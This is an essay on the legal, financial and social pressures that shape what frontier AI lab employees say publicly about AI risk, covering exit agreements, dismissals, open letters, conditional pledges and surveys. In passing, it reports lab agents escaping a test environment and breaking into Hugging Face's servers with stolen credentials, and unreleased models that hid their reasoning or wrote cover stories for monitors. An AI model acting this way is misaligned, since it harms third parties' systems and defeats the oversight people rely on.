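# Getting candid risk judgments from AI lab employees under career and legal pressure

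## What lab employees know and what keeps them from saying it

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Insiders are current and former employees and contractors who can judge the dangers of these models from evidence the public does not have. Legislators, journalists and safety researchers want to know what insiders think. Finding out is difficult because insiders have signed contracts that restrict their speech, many own part of the company, and most expect to keep working in a field with few employers.

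Outsiders often want risk judgments from AI lab employees, meaning their own opinions of how likely or how bad a harm is. Attempts to collect these judgments through open letters, surveys, forecasts, hotlines and interviews have had mixed success.

### What insiders see

Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety employees whom OpenAI had just dismissed, wrote in their October 2026 letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that people who work on safety inside a lab "see risks before anyone else". That summer's break-in at Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share models, supports their claim. A swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from a testing ground and used stolen credentials to enter Hugging Face's servers (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The public heard about it in July.

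Months earlier, two OpenAI employees had warned executives that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives answered that testing had to move fast for the models to ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports this account from a letter by twenty House Democrats, who took it from The New York Times. The lawmakers had written to OpenAI about the incidents once before, and the company's reply of 31 August did not mention the warnings.

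So the employees knew about models before release, how internal tests were conducted, and how executives weighed safety against a launch date, none of which outsiders had access to. Some insider knowledge is more technical. Tomek Korbak, one of the three, had been looking for the cause of a drop in the "chain-of-thought monitorability" of OpenAI's Astra models, meaning how well people can catch misbehaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes out. Outsiders may be able to measure such a drop once a model is on sale, but they would need inside access to trace it to a decision in training.

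Insider knowledge is also uneven. Someone who runs evaluations may know little about security incidents, and a recruiter at the same lab may know no more about either than someone who follows the news closely.

### Opinions, facts and allegations

Suppose an OpenAI employee had made three remarks in June 2026. The first, "We are not monitoring the newest models properly in testing," discloses a fact that a journalist could check against documents or with a second employee. The second, "Executives knew and misled a regulator," alleges wrongdoing that an investigator could confirm or refute. The third, "I think there is a one-in-ten chance that a test run damages somebody else's systems this year," is a risk judgment, which no document can confirm. The break-in a month later would not have proved the one-in-ten figure right either.

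Whistleblowing is an insider's disclosure of wrongdoing or danger to someone who may be able to act on it, and it usually centres on facts and allegations. A person can make a risk judgment without having witnessed misconduct or having incriminating documents. But that judgment may still rest on confidential facts, in which case the person's contracts may restrict what they can say.

### Contracts and equity

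Non-disclosure agreements (NDAs), which forbid sharing confidential information, are standard at many technology companies. They still allow employees to share opinions that reveal nothing confidential. An employee can say they put the chance of an AI catastrophe at ten per cent, but not that their estimate was five per cent before last month's internal test, so the listener hears the estimate without the reasons for it.

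A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism of the company, even criticism based on public facts. Secrecy has nothing to do with it. A former employee who reads a lab's published safety policy and calls it reckless has kept every confidence and still broken the agreement. A former OpenAI employee working at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, drew the line in a comment on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong. NDAs already prohibit any criticism that draws on something the critic observed internally, the commenter wrote, so the disparagement clause matters only for criticism that draws on public information. On a literal reading, the two contracts treat some typical remarks like this:

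| Remark by a former employee | Breach of an NDA? | Breach of a non-disparagement agreement? |
|---|---|---|
| "Advanced AI could well cause a catastrophe." | No | No, it criticises no company |
| "Going by its published policy, my old lab is careless." | No | Yes |
| "I worked on the tests, and I would not have released that model." | Doubtful, since it hints at the results | Yes |
| "The model got past its monitor in an internal test." | Yes | Probably, if it harms the lab's reputation |

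Courts may decline to enforce such terms, and whistleblower statutes override them for some disclosures, but few employees will want to test this in court.

Speaking out can also cost employees equity. Labs pay staff partly in shares or similar units that vest, or become the employee's own in stages. An employee who resigns or loses the job normally forfeits any unvested equity, which is a reason to stay employed. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Jacob Coxon gave up equity when he resigned from Anthropic with a public warning in September 2026.

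Vested equity should influence employees less because they have already earned it, but shares in a private company have no open market. Staff mostly wait for tender offers, in which the company lets investors buy employees' shares. These can be enormous. Wilson (2026), in *AI liquidity*, put the amount that OpenAI and Anthropic staff had cashed out at US$14 billion. The METR employee remembered only intermittent chances to sell OpenAI equity, and the company did not allow gifts of it to charity or to a colleague in the meantime. A lab that controls when shares can be sold keeps some power over people who left years ago. Shareholders also have an interest in the company's reputation, regardless of what they have signed.

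### The OpenAI exit agreements of 2024

OpenAI put all of these instruments into one set of exit papers. Since at least 2017, it had asked departing employees to sign a release with a lifelong non-disparagement clause. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* reproduces wording under which employees promised not to make disparaging or derogatory statements about the company to any third party, to keep the agreement's terms secret "now and forever", and to pay for all damages OpenAI might incur from a breach.

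From 2019, OpenAI's exit papers also put vested equity at risk. A separation letter required leavers to sign the release within 60 days "in order to retain such Units" (Vox, quoted by Hasnain). Leavers who declined to sign, or who signed and later broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, likely worth millions of dollars. Even acknowledging that the NDA existed violated it, according to the May 2024 Vox report that made the practice public (excerpted by the blogger Willison). The California employment lawyer Chambord Benton-Hayes told Vox that the threat to vested equity was "egregious and unusual" (quoted by Business Insider).

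Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised and wrote that he "did not know this was happening". Within days Vox obtained documents that tied equity to the exit terms and were signed by Altman and other senior executives, as Gizmodo reported. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the team had caught the problem about a month earlier. The dispute over who knew what continued into 2025. In an April court declaration covered by Fortune (2025), former employee Todor Markov accused Altman of lying to staff about his role.

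OpenAI reversed course on 23 May 2024, telling former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and never would. It promised to remove the nondisparagement clause from its exit papers and released former staff from the old clauses "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning that OpenAI had also promised not to criticise them. The release covered a majority of past employees, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), but OpenAI did not say who made up the rest.

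*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* names over 500 people who may have signed non-disparagement agreements with the company, some of whom had moved to government AI institutes or to organisations that evaluate labs. When the post appeared, only five had publicly reported being released. A few others reported that they had never been bound, including Daniel Kokotajlo, who refused to sign.

Five in 500 is a poor guide to how many people remained under the clause, since nobody had to announce a release. One former employee noticed that OpenAI's email lifted the ban on criticism but apparently left the ban on mentioning the agreement in place, and spoke up only after the company gave permission. Some emails released the recipient only from the non-disparagement and non-solicitation clauses, while in others OpenAI said it "does not intend to enforce the Agreement". The METR employee was unsure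 what legal force such an email had, because the contract required both parties to sign any change.

It is harder to say how much criticism the clause suppressed. The METR employee could not recall weighing the financial penalty, had assumed that reasonable factual criticism was allowed, and cared more about a reputation for keeping agreements. Jacob Hilton argued that the post read one of the provisions too broadly. The clause more clearly damaged the evidence available to outsiders. Because departing employees could not disclose the agreement, outsiders could not tell a contented former employee from a gagged one, and could easily take either one's silence for approval.

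### Other labs, and exit terms in 2026

Less is publicly known about other companies. In mid-2024 a LessWrong user, citing private information, claimed that Anthropic had offered at least one employee significant money for a secret promise never to criticise it. Several current and former employees replied that they were under no such agreement. The replies from current employees are weak evidence, because OpenAI employees were also shown their clause only when they left. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, then confirmed part of the claim, writing that the company had routinely put non-disparagement terms into severance agreements and some contracts outside the United States. He said it had never tied these terms to vested equity, was now removing them, and would not enforce the old ones against anyone with safety concerns. A former employee of Alphabet, Google's parent company, commented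 on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* that they were under a time-limited non-solicitation clause, which they considered far more normal.

The evidence for 2026 is mostly indirect. Coxon's case indicates that a person can still lose equity by leaving Anthropic. The three employees OpenAI dismissed that autumn publicly criticised the company about a week later, which is consistent with its promise to drop the clause, but they did not say what exit papers they had received or signed.

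### Careers, colleagues and the mission

A lab that enforces no contract can still retaliate against someone for speaking, through dismissal, demotion, legal action or other means. Much retaliation is informal, and the METR employee counted it among the biggest deterrents to safety-related criticism: a lab may become less keen to collaborate on research, apply its confidentiality rules more strictly to the critic, make life harder for the critic's colleagues, or spread falsehoods about the critic's conduct. Little of this would leave enough evidence for a lawsuit.

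The field is also small, so a bad reference from one employer can hurt someone's chances at others. Before joining OpenAI, Korbak worked at Anthropic, Mikita Balesni at the evaluator Apollo Research, and Jasmine Wang at the UK government's AI institute. Foreign staff also have to worry about their work visas, which often depend on their jobs. In the United States, holders of the common H-1B visa generally have up to 60 days after losing a job to find a new sponsor, change status or leave the country.

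Some of the restraint is voluntary. The METR employee also mentioned wanting labs to be able to trust researchers with confidential information, and said researchers generally want to be neutral experts rather than advocates. Loyalty can keep people quiet too. Korbak and colleagues wrote, a week after losing their jobs, that OpenAI had been "much more than a job" and that its mission was central to their lives. An employee who believes that a safer future depends on their lab staying ahead has a sincere reason to keep criticism internal. The same belief can lead people to speak out, as it did these three.

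### The dismissals of autumn 2026

The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on 1 October 2026. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and that Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in as an outside assessor, meaning an independent evaluator that a lab gives access to its staff, systems or documents.

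The three say that OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers. Korbak said the company told him, orally and without details, that the reason was the way he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni was told that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, with the implication that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. He had been negotiating commitments between companies to keep models monitorable. Korbak and colleagues wrote that Balesni kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything.

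OpenAI's complaint against Wang concerned an executive's email account. She had received access for recruiting work and asked the IT department to remove it, but the department didn't. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes. All three also denied leaking the story about the Astra model published by the news site The Information.

OpenAI says an investigation found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company stated in Chan's report that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told NPR, in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), that each of the three had broken the rules more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. A research leader wrote in an internal memo that OpenAI strongly agreed with the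 recommendations in their letter and does not dismiss people for raising concerns.

OpenAI has not made the specific violations public, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. Constantin later reported that the company checked the employees' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the safety group Redwood Research. This fits both accounts, because careful people use that setting as well as leakers. Both accounts could also be true, since a company can enforce a genuine rule against employees it already finds troublesome.

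Staff who remain will act on what they believe happened. According to Wang, the message to them was that anyone who raises concerns or works closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why". So far, only the three themselves, who have a stake in the matter, have claimed that colleagues have become afraid to speak. Their claim is still plausible, particularly if employees are unsure which conversations with outsiders the rules now permit.

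### Pressure to sound more worried

The pressures described so far push insiders towards silence or understatement, but others push them to speak out or overstate the risk. A frightening statement attracts attention. Coxon said that people building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all", a senior colleague publicly agreed (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026, *‘Gambling with our lives’*), and lawmakers took notice. Some insiders also want particular laws. *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have joined public campaigns to influence policy. Someone campaigning for a slowdown has reason to give the highest risk estimate in the range they privately consider plausible. A low estimate may also look naive or self-serving to safety-minded colleagues.

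This means that a listener cannot correct for insiders' fear of their employer just by adding a few points to every estimate. It is not evidence that Coxon or the colleague exaggerated.

### Three sources of error

Any attempt to learn what lab employees think can go wrong because the people who answer are unrepresentative, because they don't say what they believe, or because their beliefs are inaccurate. Suppose a lab has 1,000 employees, and 400 of them privately put the chance of an AI catastrophe above ten per cent. Half of these worried employees reply to a survey, but only a quarter of the other 600 do. Of the 350 replies, 200 come from worried employees, so 57 per cent of respondents are worried, compared with 40 per cent of all employees. This error is called non-response bias, and it arises when people who answer a survey differ from those who don't.

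Now suppose that 50 of the 200 worried respondents tick a lower figure because they fear that their manager will see the results. This is sensitivity bias, the gap between what people believe and what they report because they fear how others will receive or use the answer. In the survey results, 150 out of 350 people, or 43 per cent, now appear worried. That is close to the truth only because two errors happen to cancel, and readers of the published result could not know this.

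The usual remedy for the second error is to protect the speaker through anonymity or confidentiality, which people often confuse. A statement is anonymous if nobody, including the recipient, can tell who made it, and confidential if the recipient knows who made it but agrees not to reveal it. Anonymity removes the need to trust the recipient, but it makes it hard to verify that the speaker works at the lab. Confidentiality lets the recipient check that and ask further questions, but the speaker must rely on the recipient's discretion and may be exposed by records that a court or an employer obtains. Those records may be on the speaker's own devices, as the reported search of the OpenAI employees' phones illustrates.

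Neither form of protection makes employees' risk estimates more accurate. Even if all 1,000 employees of the hypothetical lab answered frankly, their answers would establish only that 400 of them think the risk is above ten per cent. How much weight those estimates deserve depends on how well people with their knowledge can forecast an event that has never happened.

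## Resignations, open letters and conditional pledges

Most of what outsiders know about insiders' risk judgments comes from public speech, such as resignation posts, replies on social media and signatures on open letters. These forms differ in how much the speaker risks and how fully the speaker can express an opinion. People who sign a letter endorse wording that somebody else chose, often in large numbers and at little risk, whereas those who resign choose their own words but give up their jobs.

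### The statements of September 2026

Jacob Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. On 8 September 2026 he resigned and explained why in seven posts on X. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", meaning AI that surpasses people in nearly everything and builds its own successors. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), published five days later, put the thread's views at 169 million.

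In one post, Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", yet he had heard the same people express fear. If he is right, senior staff understate their concern in public, which is a case of sensitivity bias. He named nobody, so outsiders have only his word for it.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), replied 83 minutes after that post that staff "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He personally put the chance above ten per cent within the next decade and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces his reply and several others. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI had no figure for literal extinction but called the pace "frankly terrifying". Anna Wang, who had moved from Google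 DeepMind to Anthropic, described Coxon's view as common among peers. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board, saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

These statements are easy to over-read, because someone who believes that AI "could" kill everyone may put the chance at one per cent or at fifty. Only Hubinger gave a number, and "above ten per cent" sets no upper limit. The time spans also differ, since Coxon was writing about the end of this decade and Hubinger about the next ten years. Retellings changed Hubinger's estimate further. In paddo's summary it applies to "this decade", and The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* (2026) reduced it to a "nonzero chance".

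Coxon's warning cost him more than a reply on X would have. He told Mills that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity there would have vested, although he still held equity in OpenAI. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he expected that pressure to race would lead companies to cut corners later. The year's most widely read insider warning was therefore a forecast and disclosed no misconduct at Anthropic.

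Within days Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him" and published a plan under which the company would keep building. Hubinger had spoken before Amodei did. Anyone at Anthropic who spoke afterwards was largely agreeing with the chief executive, which takes less courage and gives outsiders less information.

### The "fear marketing" charge

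Anthropic was then weeks away from listing its shares, at a valuation that could reach two trillion dollars. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported that many people took Hubinger's post for either a communications blunder or calculated "fear marketing", in which a company advertises how powerful its technology is by calling it deadly. Earlier in the year, The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* had raised a similar suspicion by setting the labs' warnings beside their product releases and preparations to go public.

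Coxon had anticipated the charge in his thread ("This is not a marketing stunt") and told Mills that he no longer gained from a higher Anthropic valuation. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, wrote that he would burn his equity "to the ground in a heartbeat" for a one per cent better chance of survival, and that he and his colleagues were simply scared. Zeteo asked whether he would still do so once the listing had made the shares worth billions. The question is fair because nobody could take him up on the offer.

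The charge that risk warnings are meant to promote stock is more convincing against companies than against individual employees. Executives may well profit when investors hear that AI is immensely powerful. But Hubinger also told investors that Anthropic had no plan for controlling what it was trying to build, and Coxon told them that the company was irresponsible. Those statements are unlikely to help sell stock. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023, had no share listing to promote when he put the risk of extinction at 10 to 20 per cent.

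A company could still tolerate sincere warnings because they don't hurt its sales. Anthropic later had a record stock market debut. Even if that were the company's motive, Hubinger could believe every word of the post.

### A second resignation, and two dozen unnamed sources

David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, announced in early October that he had quit. In an Atlantic essay quoted in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), he wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" and that this no longer works as AI grows more capable. He wanted labs to copy nuclear power plants, with layers of backup and slow planning, so that a single human mistake cannot end in disaster. He wrote that his colleagues were smart and tried to make good choices, but that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without the care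 he thought necessary. OpenAI answered that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage.

Robinson's complaint is easier to check than an extinction estimate, because an inspector with access could find out whether the backups were missing.

In late November more than two dozen people spoke to a reporter without being publicly named. According to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), many employees of the two labs no longer believed that the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. The sources described models that were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and models that hid their reasoning or wrote a "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Some sources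 thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted companies to stop training new models. Several employees said that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

An OpenAI spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and said that one model's pretraining had been delayed for security reasons.

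The unnamed sources gave more detail than the named ones. Hubinger and Wolfe gave opinions under their own names and revealed nothing confidential, whereas the people who talked to Mills described test results, which would probably have breached an NDA. But their anonymity makes their claims harder to assess. The sources were "familiar with the internal debates", so they may not all have worked at the labs, and nobody outside Axios can tell how many of them made any given claim. It is also unclear how many people "many employees" refers to, since it could mean dozens or thousands.

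### "Pacing the Frontier"

Coxon signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that lab employees published on 28 July, six weeks before he resigned. Hubinger, Robinson, Wolfe and Thomas also signed it, as did the three safety employees whom OpenAI dismissed that autumn. Readers could not have told from the list that Coxon would resign, since his entry reads "Jacob Coxon — Anthropic".

The signers saw "a real risk" that AI development accelerates "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. They gave no probability, did not mention extinction and did not ask for a slowdown now.

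The blogger thezvi, who endorsed the statement, thought its vagueness was deliberate and that the word "stop" would have lost many signatures (*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, replied that the statement was still "softpedaling". He argued that engineers who disagreed about whether a bridge would collapse would not open a joint statement by saying how much it could improve commutes. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that they did not want a pause.

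Seventy signers left comments under their names, which show that people with very different views signed the same text. Nate Kratzer, a data scientist at Meta, thought good outcomes were the most likely. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world may soon need a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban, and Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic, called the industry's course "insane and suicidal".

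A signature on an open letter is evidence of concern only to the extent that worried employees are more likely to sign than calmer ones. Suppose 40 per cent of the employees who see a letter are worried, meaning that they put the chance of catastrophe above ten per cent. If 90 per cent of them sign a mild letter and 80 per cent of their calmer colleagues do too, 43 per cent of signers are worried, barely more than the 40 per cent in the whole group. If the letter instead demands an immediate halt, and 30 per cent of the worried employees sign but only 2 per cent of the others, 91 per cent of signers are worried. But 84 per cent of the group sign the first letter and only 13 per cent sign the second, so organisers who want a long list of names have to choose wording that reveals little about any one signer.

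*Pacing the Frontier* is one of the milder statements. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it as companies. A junior employee could sign it in good conscience and please management whether they thought catastrophe very unlikely or nearly certain.

### Who signed, and who withheld a name

*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a plain-text copy of the public list, recorded 1,134 signers on the day of publication. Of these, 867 gave names and 267 appeared as "Anonymous" with an employer. The total passed 1,200 within a day. Andrew Trask, quoted by thezvi, divided each company's signatures on the evening of 28 July by the number of employees LinkedIn showed for it.

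| Employer | Signers in the captured list | Of these, anonymous | Anonymous share | Signers that evening as a share of staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 128 | 24% | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 58 | 18% | 3.3% |
| Google | 191 | 67 | 35% | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | 11 | 18% | not calculated |

The remaining signers came from smaller labs and a few other companies; three of them were anonymous. Trask's percentages are rough. The Google staff count seems to cover only DeepMind, its AI laboratory, but the signers include at least one person from Google Cloud, so the true share is probably lower. Not every signer had inside knowledge of model risks, since the list includes recruiters, account executives and a content producer.

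Google's signers withheld their names about twice as often as OpenAI's. This difference does not show that Google's employees had more to fear from their employer, because the list leaves out people who were too afraid to sign. At Anthropic, 128 employees stayed anonymous on a text that their chief executive had signed. Some of them may have been hiding their names from someone other than Anthropic, such as a future employer, an immigration officer or strangers online.

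Readers can look up the named signers, but they have to trust the organisers about the other 267. The captured entries contain no evidence of employment. The organisers knew who was behind at least one pseudonym, since the OpenAI employee "roon" reported signing with a real name and the organisers then replacing it with the pen name. If the organisers checked where the anonymous signers worked, they knew those signers' identities and withheld them from the public.

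The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, used email verification for its 2023 statement on extinction risk. Checks of this kind carry a risk for employees, because confirming a work address may leave a record on the employer's servers.

### The "right to warn" letter of 2024

An earlier letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, had far fewer signers and much sharper wording. Thirteen people signed it in June 2024, weeks after OpenAI's exit terms became public. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two had worked at Google DeepMind. The signers named human extinction among the possible harms. They asked companies to drop non-disparagement terms that cover risk concerns, allow open criticism, and set up an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent body. They also asked companies not to retaliate against people who go public after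 other routes have failed.

Six of the thirteen signers in 2024 were anonymous, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Two years later, 272 OpenAI employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* by name. This may be because speaking had become safer, but the two groups also made different requests. The 2024 signers criticised their employers and demanded concessions, while the 2026 signers asked the government for help with a problem that their employers also acknowledged. At least three of the seven people named in 2024 (Neel Nanda, William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler) signed both letters.

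### Preference falsification and thresholds

Coxon's complaint about softened phrasing fits a more general idea from the economist Timur Kuran. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), he defined preference falsification as misrepresenting what one wants because of perceived social pressure. The idea extends to beliefs. A false statement misleads colleagues more than silence would, because they take it for a real opinion. If many people falsify their views, each of them thinks the others are content and expects to be alone in dissenting. Kuran used this to explain why the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe surprised even their participants.

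In a 1978 article, *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Mark Granovetter gave each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. Suppose ten employees all privately think their lab is reckless, and their thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The employee with threshold 0 speaks first, which is enough for the employee with threshold 1 to speak. Those two are enough for the employee with threshold 2, and so on until all ten have spoken.

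If a single threshold rises from 1 to 2, the first employee still speaks. Everyone else is now waiting for at least two others to speak, so nobody follows and the lab has only one critic.

Let F(n) be the number of people whose threshold is n or lower. If n people have spoken, F(n) will have spoken by the end of the next round, so speech spreads as long as F(n) is greater than n and stops when the two are equal. In the first group, F(0) = 1, F(1) = 2 and so on up to F(9) = 10. In the second group, F(0) = 1 and F(1) = 1, so speech stops after one person.

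The average threshold has moved only from 4.5 to 4.6, and nobody's opinion of the lab has changed. But an outsider who counted speakers would think that the first lab was in revolt and that all but one employee at the second were content.

### Does the model fit September?

Parts of the episode look like a cascade. Coxon posted first, Hubinger followed within an hour and a half, and Wolfe then quoted Hubinger's post rather than Coxon's. Robinson and the sources for the November report came later. Wolfe's tone had also changed since July, when Wolfe wrote in measured terms under *Pacing the Frontier* about transparency and verifiable international coordination. In September, Wolfe wrote that humanity would be "quite lucky" to find and stay on a safe path.

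But people may also have changed their minds. The Hugging Face break-in became public in July, and news of further incidents at several labs followed over the summer. Or they may have held the same views in June, when they would have told anyone who asked, and spoken up in September because millions of people were now asking.

Much of the alarm was already public. Amodei had told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25 per cent chance of things going "really, really badly", and Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) described warnings and protest resignations at several labs in February. The model applies poorly to people who were already speaking freely. It may apply better to ordinary researchers than to executives and safety leads, but the September posts can't show this without evidence of what the same researchers privately thought before Coxon posted.

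Thresholds can also rise. Whatever OpenAI's reasons for the autumn dismissals, some colleagues may now wait for more people to speak out before they do, and one such person is enough to stop a chain like the one above.

Several signers of *Pacing the Frontier* seem to have seen their signatures as a way to let others know they shared the same concerns. John Schulman, chief scientist of the lab Thinking Machines, signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge", meaning that people know something and also know that others know it. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, wrote that coordination becomes possible once people at each lab see that people at the others also want to slow down. Even a mild letter that reveals little about individual risk estimates can show worried employees that others are worried too.

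### Conditional pledges

With a conditional pledge, nobody has to go first. People sign in confidence, and the organiser releases the names only when enough of them have signed. In the second group of ten, where the cascade failed, an organiser could promise not to publish any names until three people had signed. The employee with threshold 0 and the two with threshold 2 can all accept this, because each will be named alongside two others. Once those three names are public, the employee with threshold 3 will sign too, and the rest follow.

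A proposal posted in May 2026, *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, applied the idea to a work stoppage. Each researcher would promise to stop doing work that advances AI capabilities for at least K months if at least N employees of each frontier lab signed the same promise. The poster left both numbers open and suggested surveying employees first to find terms they could accept. Pledgers would give their real names and prove where they worked. Until the condition was met, a website would show only running totals for unnamed companies ("Org. A: 27").

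The poster had no solution for confirming that someone worked at a lab without alerting the lab, or for keeping the names from leaking before the pledge was triggered, and conceded that there was probably no "zero-risk way to authenticate a work email address". People who stopped work against their managers' wishes could lose their jobs, and foreign staff could also lose their visas. The list of labs included Alibaba and DeepSeek, whose employees might face government scrutiny as well.

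Requiring N people from *each* lab also lets the lab with the fewest willing employees prevent the stoppage. *Pacing the Frontier* asked far less of its signers, yet thezvi noticed that Elon Musk's xAI was conspicuously missing. If nobody at xAI pledged, no number of pledges from Anthropic employees would trigger the stoppage.

The running totals would also be ambiguous evidence of belief. The proposal presents them as stronger evidence than an open letter because pledgers commit to a sacrifice, but that is true only if they expect the condition to be met. People who think it never will be can sign without expecting to give anything up, and people who are deeply worried may refuse because they don't trust the website.

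Employees would sign a pledge to speak more readily than a pledge to stop work, because they would risk much less. Each could, for example, give an organiser a risk estimate, to be published under the employee's name once a hundred colleagues had done the same. Readers would then get actual numbers. The pledge would not solve the verification problem, and the organiser would hold a list that an employer might want to obtain.

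### Why the speakers are not a sample

In July 2026, LinkedIn listed about 16,000 employees at OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Suppose that eight of them publicly warn of catastrophe in one week. If one in 200 worried employees is willing to do this, 1,600 are worried, or a tenth of the staff. If only one in 1,500 is willing, 12,000 are worried, or three-quarters of the staff. Nobody knows the real rate, so we can't tell from the eight warnings how many employees are worried.

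The rate also differs from person to person. A safety researcher has more reason to discuss extinction than someone who sells subscriptions, and a citizen with savings risks less by speaking out than a colleague on a visa. Politics adds to the risk. President Trump called the appeals for a slowdown a "hoax", The New Voice of Ukraine reported. Journalists then select among the people who do speak. Zeteo looked for experts who were warning that AI could kill everyone, so its article would not have included an employee who was calm about the risk.

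Resignations are even more lopsided, because nobody quits in protest over a risk they consider small. Resignations also change the average view of the remaining staff. When Coxon left, Anthropic's remaining staff became very slightly less worried on average, though nobody there had changed their mind. If enough people followed him, a later survey of current employees would find less worry for that reason alone.

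## Direct surveys of lab staff

A survey can reach employees who never sign a letter or resign in protest, including those who think the danger is small. It could ask everyone at a lab the same questions, but the large surveys on AI risk have gone to AI researchers in general, many of whom have never worked at a frontier lab.

### Who is on the list

According to its *FAQ*, the research group AI Impacts wrote in 2023 to about 20,000 people who had published in six leading AI research venues, which was everyone it could find contact details for. Of these, 2,778 replied. University College London (UCL) ran a larger survey in the summer of 2024, with 4,260 respondents (Tech Brew, 2025).

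A list of published researchers is a poor substitute for a list of lab staff. It includes professors who have never seen an unreleased model and leaves out the engineers, security staff and managers who don't publish.

Conjecture, a start-up working on AI alignment, surveyed its own staff in April 2023, and 23 of them responded. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI getting out of control was 70 per cent, and 80 per cent when the question also covered misuse. These figures are weak evidence of the danger itself, because Conjecture's chief executive had founded the company in the belief that advanced AI was close and very dangerous, so people who disagreed had little reason to apply. Employees may also have known which answer their boss would give. Similar estimates from Meta's staff would be far more surprising, because people don't have to fear AI to be hired there.

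AIWI, a nonprofit that campaigns for protections for AI employees, developed the most relevant survey with Coventry University in 2026. Any employee of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic or Meta can take part. A recruiter's answers therefore count as much as a safety researcher's, unless both state their roles. The invitation does not mention former employees, who can often talk more freely.

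### How the invitation reaches them

AIWI asks people to answer on a personal device and a private network, and offers a QR code to anyone who opens the survey at work and wants to switch to a phone. This is sensible because an employer can log the sites its laptops visit. The core questions take five minutes, and an optional second part takes another ten.

The open link is a weakness because AIWI can't count the employees who saw the invitation and ignored it. Employees with something to report have a reason to click on a link from an organisation that campaigns for employee protections, but those who are content may not bother, and others may be too afraid to respond.

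AI Impacts wrote to each researcher individually, so it could calculate its response rate, 15 per cent. It described the topic vaguely as "the future of AI progress" to avoid attracting people who already worried about extinction. It also offered payment, typically $50, and sent many reminders. In 2022, 8 or 9 per cent of the people it contacted had answered before the reminders, and about 17 per cent afterwards. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, puts the response rate of UCL's competing survey at 4 per cent, though she has a stake in the comparison.

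### What the missing answers could hide

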